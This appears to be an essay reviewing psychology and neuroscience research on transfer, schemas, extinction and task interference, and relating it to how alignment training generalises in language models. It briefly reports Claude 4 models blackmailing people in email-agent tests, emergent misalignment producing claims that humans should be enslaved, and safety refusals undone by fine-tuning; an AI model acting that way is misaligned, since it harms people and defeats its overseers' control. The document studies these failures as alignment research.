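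### What carries over to a new task

Bransford and Schwartz write in *Rethinking Transfer* (1999) that educators around 1900 widely assumed that studying demanding subjects such as Latin improved a pupil's general powers of learning and attention. Thorndike and Woodworth tested this kind of claim on small tasks in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (1901). Five people practised marking every word containing both *e* and *s* in a book. Before and after this practice, they marked words with other pairs of letters, misspelled words, and every capital A on a sheet of 500 letters.

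The practice helped less with the other tasks. Accuracy improved most for two pairs that each share a letter with the practised pair (*s* and *p*, *e* and *r*), and only on pages like those in the practice book. Another subject spent about 250 minutes marking English verbs and became 30% faster, but became only 4% faster at marking other parts of speech and made 50 errors instead of 15. Even the 4% may not be transfer, because eight people who took three of the letter tests twice without practice in between were 5% to 14% faster the second time. Thorndike and Woodworth explained the transfer they did find by "identical elements" shared by the two tasks, such as a habit of looking for the letter *s*.

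If models learn this way, safety training should affect a new situation only to the extent that it resembles the training examples. Some results fit this prediction. For example, Claude 4 models, which learned good conduct mostly from ordinary chats, sometimes blackmailed people in tests that put them in charge of an email account. Emergent misalignment is harder to explain, because writing insecure code has no obvious element in common with saying that humans should be enslaved.

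The shared element may be a malicious character, as a defender of the theory could argue, but anyone who looks for a shared element after seeing the result will probably find one. The theory can predict results only if researchers measure the similarity first. Zhao and colleagues did something like this when they measured each system prompt's distance from a model's default state before testing how widely a behaviour spread.

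Harry Harlow's monkeys transferred a more general skill, the ability to learn from a single outcome. *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys* (Medin, 1972) describes Harlow's 1949 experiment, in which monkeys worked through 344 problems. In each problem, they chose several times between two new objects, only one of which earned a reward. The first choice was a guess, so the second showed how much a monkey had learned from one outcome. The second choice was right 52% of the time on the first eight problems, which is close to chance, and more than 90% of the time on the last 112.

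The correct object in one problem did not indicate which object would be correct in the next, so the monkeys had learned more than the answers to particular problems. Harlow called what they acquired a learning set. Variety in the training problems seems to matter for acquiring one. In a later experiment that Medin reviews, monkeys trained for 2,000 trials on only six problems did about as well on new problems as monkeys with no earlier training.

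These experiments suggest that a model with more varied pretraining should need fewer examples to learn a new kind of behavior. The evidence from models is indirect. LIMA found that more varied prompts helped, but it varied the fine-tuning data rather than the pretraining data. To test the prediction properly, researchers would have to change the variety of the pretraining data while keeping the number of tokens the same.

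### Benefits that appear only after more learning

Harlow measured how fast the monkeys learned, whereas Thorndike and Woodworth measured how well people did on a new task without practising it first. Bransford and Schwartz argue that the second kind of test misses much of what earlier learning does. They propose also testing how well earlier learning prepares people for future learning.

In one study, ten- and eleven-year-olds and college students wrote plans for saving the bald eagle from extinction. Neither group had studied the subject, and both produced poor plans. When the researchers asked what they would want to find out, the children mostly asked about individual eagles, such as how big they were and what they ate. The college students asked about ecosystems, predators and whether the threats had changed. Their education had probably prepared them better to learn a solution, even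 though it had not given them one.

A second study by the same researchers, first described in *A Time for Telling* (Schwartz and Bransford, 1998), tested the idea with a controlled comparison. Some students looked for patterns in simplified data from memory experiments, while others summarised a textbook chapter that described and explained the same experiments. Both groups then heard a lecture on memory and predicted the results of a new experiment. The students who had analysed the data did much better. A third group analysed the data twice but heard no lecture, and did very poorly, so a study without the lecture would have made analysing the data look useless.

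If language models learn in a similar way, two base models could behave equally well before alignment training and differ afterwards. Three studies of models support this prediction. Jain and colleagues' story models performed equally well at first, but those that had learned about plot twists in pretraining relearned them faster. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, most of the difference in behaviour between models appeared only after post-training. Li and colleagues' model trained on 4chan posts looked worse than the other model before correction and better after it, so a developer who tested only the base models would have rejected the posts as pretraining data.

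Students in the memory study compared data from contrasting conditions, such as recall with and without a delay. This suggests that pretraining documents might prepare a model better if they show good and bad conduct in the same situation rather than in unrelated ones. Tice and colleagues' results don't test this, because they put documents about good AI systems and documents about bad ones in the pretraining data of separate models.

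### Does the framework have to come first?

Human experiments provide clearer evidence about order than the experiments on models do. In 1972, Bransford and Johnson gave people a passage about washing clothes that began with instructions to "arrange items into different groups" and never mentioned the topic. The Teaching Professor's *Having Knowledge Is Not the Same as Using It* reports that people who learned the topic before the passage gave it an average comprehension rating of 64% and recalled 32% of it. Those who learned the topic only afterwards scored 30% and 15%, no better than people who never learned it (33% and 16%). According to the teaching site InThinking, 52 people took part, so each group was small.

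Everyone in this experiment presumably knew how to wash clothes. The topic helped because it made people use that knowledge while taking in the passage. Schwartz and Bransford point out that this can't work for students without relevant knowledge. The closest parallel in a model is therefore a prompt that accompanies the training examples, not a separate, earlier stage of training on documents.

Two results from models fit this interpretation. In *Shallow Beliefs*, the idea that cheating is useful prevented wider misalignment when it appeared in the training prompts, but not when it appeared in earlier documents. In inoculation midtraining, the marker in the prompts worked much better if the model had already read what the marker meant, much as the title "washing clothes" helps only readers who know what that involves.

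But the result doesn't show that principles must come before examples in a model's training. People heard the passage once and then had to remember it, whereas a model can train on the same examples repeatedly, and a later stage of training can change how it uses them.

David Ausubel's advance organisers are a closer match for documents about a model spec. In 1960, he gave students an organiser, a short passage of general ideas, before they read a 2,500-word article on the properties of carbon steel. A control group read other background material instead. *Ausubel*, a page of reading notes by Matuschak, puts the benefit at roughly half a standard deviation. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average student with an organiser would have done better than about 69% of the control group.

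Later reviewers disagreed about whether organisers help. Barnes and Clawson concluded in 1975 that those then in use did not help. Mayer (1979), in *Can Advance Organizers Influence Meaningful Learning?*, replied that their review did not represent the theory properly, measured learning poorly and included badly controlled experiments. In the early 1980s, two meta-analyses found that organisers helped students of all abilities.

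The evidence on training models on documents is also mixed, as the repeat of the cheese experiment showed, but this similarity doesn't tell us much. An organiser is a short passage that a student reads once, while developers train models on millions of tokens of documents. Anyone could also cite the research on organisers to explain either a success or a failure. We could use it to make predictions only if there were an agreed account of when organisers work, which is what the reviewers were arguing about.

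### Learning within an existing structure

Earlier learning can also greatly speed up later learning. *Spacing Repetitions Over Long Timescales* describes an experiment that Tse and colleagues published in 2007. Over several weeks, rats learned that each of six flavours meant that food was buried in a particular place in an arena. They then learned two new flavours, each paired with a new place, after a single trial. The new memories stopped depending on the hippocampus, a brain region important for forming memories, within 48 hours rather than the usual weeks.

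Psychologists call such an organised body of knowledge a schema, and it may contain more than the facts researchers set out to teach. In *Offline generative network reconfiguration guides insight-like accelerated learning by assimilation into schema* (2026), rats trained for 30 days on a similar task in a maze with six flavours. Over the first ten days, their score rose from about 18% to 56%, mainly because they learned general rules such as not returning to an arm they had already visited. Rules like these, as well as a mental map of flavours and places, may help explain why later learning is faster.

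If alignment training works the same way, a model should quickly learn to refuse a new category of request when it already has well-organised knowledge of the subject. A few sample conversations in Lin and colleagues' prompt made base models refuse most openly harmful requests, which fits this prediction. But Rathi and Radford's filtered model learned to refuse health questions without having seen medical words, so a model can also learn to refuse through a shortcut.

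The number of trials also means something different for a model than for a person or an animal. Developers choose how far each training step moves the weights, so they can make a model learn a single example in one step if they accept enough damage to other things it has learned. The useful comparison is therefore between two models trained with the same settings, one with the relevant knowledge and one without.

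Experiments on monkeys come closer to distinguishing between reusing earlier learning and building something new. A brain-computer interface records neural activity and uses a program called a decoder to turn it into cursor movement. As *Emerging ideas and tools to study the emergent properties* explains, this lets researchers decide exactly how neural activity affects the cursor. During ordinary movements, neural activity covers only a small part of the patterns that would be possible if each neuron varied independently. Neuroscientists call this part the neural manifold.

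Suppose a monkey moves a cursor using two neurons whose activities, *a* and *b*, have always risen and fallen together. At first, the cursor moves right when *a* + *b* is high and left when it is low. If researchers reverse the directions, the monkey only has to use its old patterns differently. If they instead make the cursor's speed depend on *a* − *b*, the cursor will not move until the monkey produces a new pattern, in which the two neurons' activities differ.

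*Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* cites a 2014 experiment of this kind by Sadtler and colleagues. The monkeys quickly learned new decoders that fitted their existing patterns of neural activity, but not decoders that required new patterns. In 2019, Oby and colleagues found that new patterns did appear after days of practice, so the limit was not permanent.

By analogy, alignment training should be faster when it can use features the base model already has than when it has to build new ones. Jain and colleagues' counting model fits this prediction, since it built a new ability only when its old one gave wrong answers. But in their later work, safety training produced a signal in directions that the original weights hardly used, and there was no sign that this was especially slow. Training can change any weight in a network, whereas some physical connections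 in a monkey's brain may take longer to change.

The manifold may look smaller than it is because most experiments use simple tasks, which could produce simple patterns of activity, according to the same work that cites Sadtler's experiment. Researchers who use a sparse autoencoder to look for a base model's features have a similar problem, because the features they find depend heavily on the text used to train the autoencoder.

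### When a suppressed response returns

Experiments on extinction are the usual comparison for alignment that fails. Typically, an animal first learns to fear a tone that predicts a shock in one place (context A). Researchers then play the tone without the shock in another place (context B) until the fear fades. When the animal returns to context A, its fear of the tone comes back. *Reminder Cues Modulate the Renewal Effect in Human Predictive Learning* calls this ABA renewal, and explains that extinction suppresses what the animal first learned without erasing it.

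*Renewal and reacquisition of substance-associated relapse* (2026) describes extinction as a new memory that competes with the old one and depends on context. *Minding the Gap* credits Bouton and Bolles with finding that the original response carries over readily to new contexts, while extinction tends not to.

Renewal can also happen when each stage takes place in a different context (ABC), or when only the test does (AAB). These forms seem to be weaker. *Comparing ABA, AAB, and ABC Renewal of Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioned Responding* (2020) found that ABA renewal was more reliable than ABC renewal in rats trained with alcohol or sugar, and found no AAB renewal. One explanation is that the animal associates the original context with the reward, so returning there adds to the response.

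For a chat model, ordinary documents correspond roughly to context A and conversations with an assistant to context B. We would then expect behaviour that safety training suppressed to return when a prompt looks less like a chat. This fits the observation that post-trained models mostly continue text as a base model would when the usual chat markers are missing. The Claude 4 models' misbehaviour in the email tests also fits, though it is more like ABC renewal.

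A simpler explanation is that safety training generalises poorly beyond its examples. The renewal account also predicts that harmful replies will return more often in a format that resembles pretraining documents than in an unfamiliar format equally different from a chat. The pretraining-like format would be like returning to context A, and the unfamiliar one like entering context C.

The parallel also has gaps. In extinction, researchers stop following the tone with a shock or a reward, whereas safety training teaches the model a different reply and may also penalise the old one. Punishment is a closer match when training does penalise the old reply. *Context-induced relapse after extinction versus punishment* (Marchant, Campbell and colleagues, 2018) reviews experiments in which rats return to seeking drugs in the original context after either extinction or punishment. Animals can also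 recover a suppressed response just because time has passed, but a model with fixed weights can't, because nothing in it changes between conversations.

Renewal also differs from elasticity in that an animal's response returns just because its surroundings have changed, while elasticity depends on further training. Reacquisition, in which the animal resumes the old behaviour after extinction, is a better comparison when it involves new rewards. Something similar happens in models when plot twists come back faster after retraining.

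### People and networks on the same task

Most of these comparisons rely on separate experiments with very different tasks. *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference* (Holton, Braun and colleagues, 2025) compares 305 people with small neural networks on the same task. Each person had a matching network that received the same examples in the same order.

The learners had to place six imaginary plants on a ring, first at their summer location and then at their winter one. The winter location was a fixed angle from the summer one, such as 120 degrees clockwise. After 120 trials of this task (A), the learners had 120 trials with six new plants (B). The angle stayed the same for some learners and changed by 30 degrees (the "near" group) or 180 degrees (the "far" group) for others. All the learners then went back to the first six plants, without feedback on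 the winter locations.

Networks in the near group started well on task B because the rule from task A was almost right. When they returned to task A, they used the rule from task B, so they had completely overwritten the earlier one. Networks in the far group learned task B more slowly but kept the rule from task A. The angle between the activation directions that represented the two tasks was 0 degrees in the near group, where the networks had reused the same representation, and 90 degrees in the far group, where they had built a separate one.

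People showed the same pattern, but more weakly. The near group did better than the far group at the start of task B, but was more likely to use the wrong rule when it returned to task A. *The effects of task similarity during representation learning* (2025) likewise found interference in both brains and networks when two tasks had similar but not identical dimensions.

About half of the near group applied the new rule to the old plants. Holton and colleagues call these people lumpers. The rest, the splitters, went back to the old rule. The researchers reproduced much of this difference by changing the size of the networks' initial weights. Small weights led to "rich" networks, which represented both tasks in nearly the same way, while large weights led to "lazy" networks, which kept the tasks mostly separate.

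| Measure | Lumpers | Splitters | Rich networks | Lazy networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in accuracy at the start of task B | 6 points | 21 points | 17 points | 43 points |
| Accuracy for a plant without winter feedback | 81% | 69% | 94% | 59% |
| Accuracy for summer locations | 60% | 67% | 65% | 69% |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the error as a share of 180 degrees, so guessing gives about 50%. Lumpers were better at applying the rule, but greater effort alone doesn't explain this, because splitters were better at remembering individual plants.

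These results suggest why reuse and fragility might go together. If safety training reuses representations that many other tasks also use, a model can learn it quickly, but later training on those tasks can easily disturb what it learned. Elasticity is another explanation for this fragility, based on the small amount of alignment data. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by keeping the amount of later training fixed and varying how much its representations overlap with those of safety training.

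The evidence on overlap is mixed. Qi and colleagues' chat model lost far more of its safety after training on harmful examples than after training on summaries or database queries. But harmful examples teach harmful replies directly, so overlap may not be the reason. Guo and colleagues found that even 100 ordinary examples could undo most refusals, though we might expect ordinary requests to resemble the far condition. Training on them may overlap with safety training more than it seems to, since both affect how the assistant begins its replies.

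Reusing earlier learning doesn't always overwrite it. In the wrapper experiment, the old ability to count was still intact after fine-tuning. Holton's networks had only two layers and no non-linear steps, though the main results also held in a slightly more complex network. A model with many layers has more places to add a change without overwriting anything.

### How far the comparison goes

Similar behaviour can come from different mechanisms, even within one species. Harlow's monkeys seemed to have learned a strategy of repeating choices that earned a reward and changing those that did not. Medin argues that they may only have carried over expectations of reward from familiar objects to similar new ones. Either mechanism would produce the same improvement on new problems. Holton and colleagues make a similar point about their own results, since they had no recordings of brain activity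 and the size of a network's initial weights has no known counterpart in the brain.

Brains also protect old memories in ways that ordinary training does not. Holton and colleagues note that the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, can learn a new task quickly before other parts of the brain gradually absorb it. The brain may also replay earlier experiences, including during sleep, and make important connections harder to change. A prompt gives a language model something like fast, temporary learning, but its contents enter the weights only if developers train on them.

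These differences may matter more over longer periods. Holton's experiment took about 35 minutes, too short for sleep to play a part. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* starts from the opposite observation, that people can learn many tasks in sequence with little damage to earlier ones, while networks struggle to. Both findings could be true if new learning disrupts people's earlier learning over minutes but does little damage to it over days.

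Language models also train on far more data, with trillions of tokens compared with 300 trials for Holton's participants and 344 problems for Harlow's monkeys. The people and animals had learned a great deal before these experiments, but nobody knows exactly what, whereas researchers can control everything a model is trained on. Researchers can also train exact copies of one model differently, which is impossible with people or animals.

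Some of the parallels only give new names to results we already have. Calling pretrained knowledge a schema, or documents about a model spec an advance organiser, doesn't help us predict which training will work. The same is true of "identical elements" unless researchers identify the elements in advance. Other parallels suggest experiments that could prove them wrong, as the table shows.

| Finding in people or animals | Experiment with models | Result that would count against the parallel |
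|---|---|---|
| Contrasting examples prepare students for a lecture | Pretrain on good and bad conduct, either in matching situations or in unrelated ones, then give the same alignment training | Both models behave equally well afterwards |
| Monkeys quickly learn tasks that fit existing neural patterns | Teach two equally simple rules for refusing, only one of which matches a distinction in the base model's activations | Both rules need the same number of examples |
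| Suppressed responses return more reliably in the original context than in a new one | Test refusals in a document format and in an invented format, both equally unlike a chat | Refusals fall by the same amount in both |
| Similar tasks interfere more than very different ones | Fine-tune on harmless tasks whose overlap with safety training researchers have measured beforehand | The loss of refusals does not depend on the overlap |

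In the second experiment, the rule that matches an existing distinction might also be easier to detect from the wording. The model could then learn it faster through a shortcut, as Rathi and Radford's model did with unfamiliar medical words. Researchers would therefore have to test both rules on requests where the wording gives no clue.
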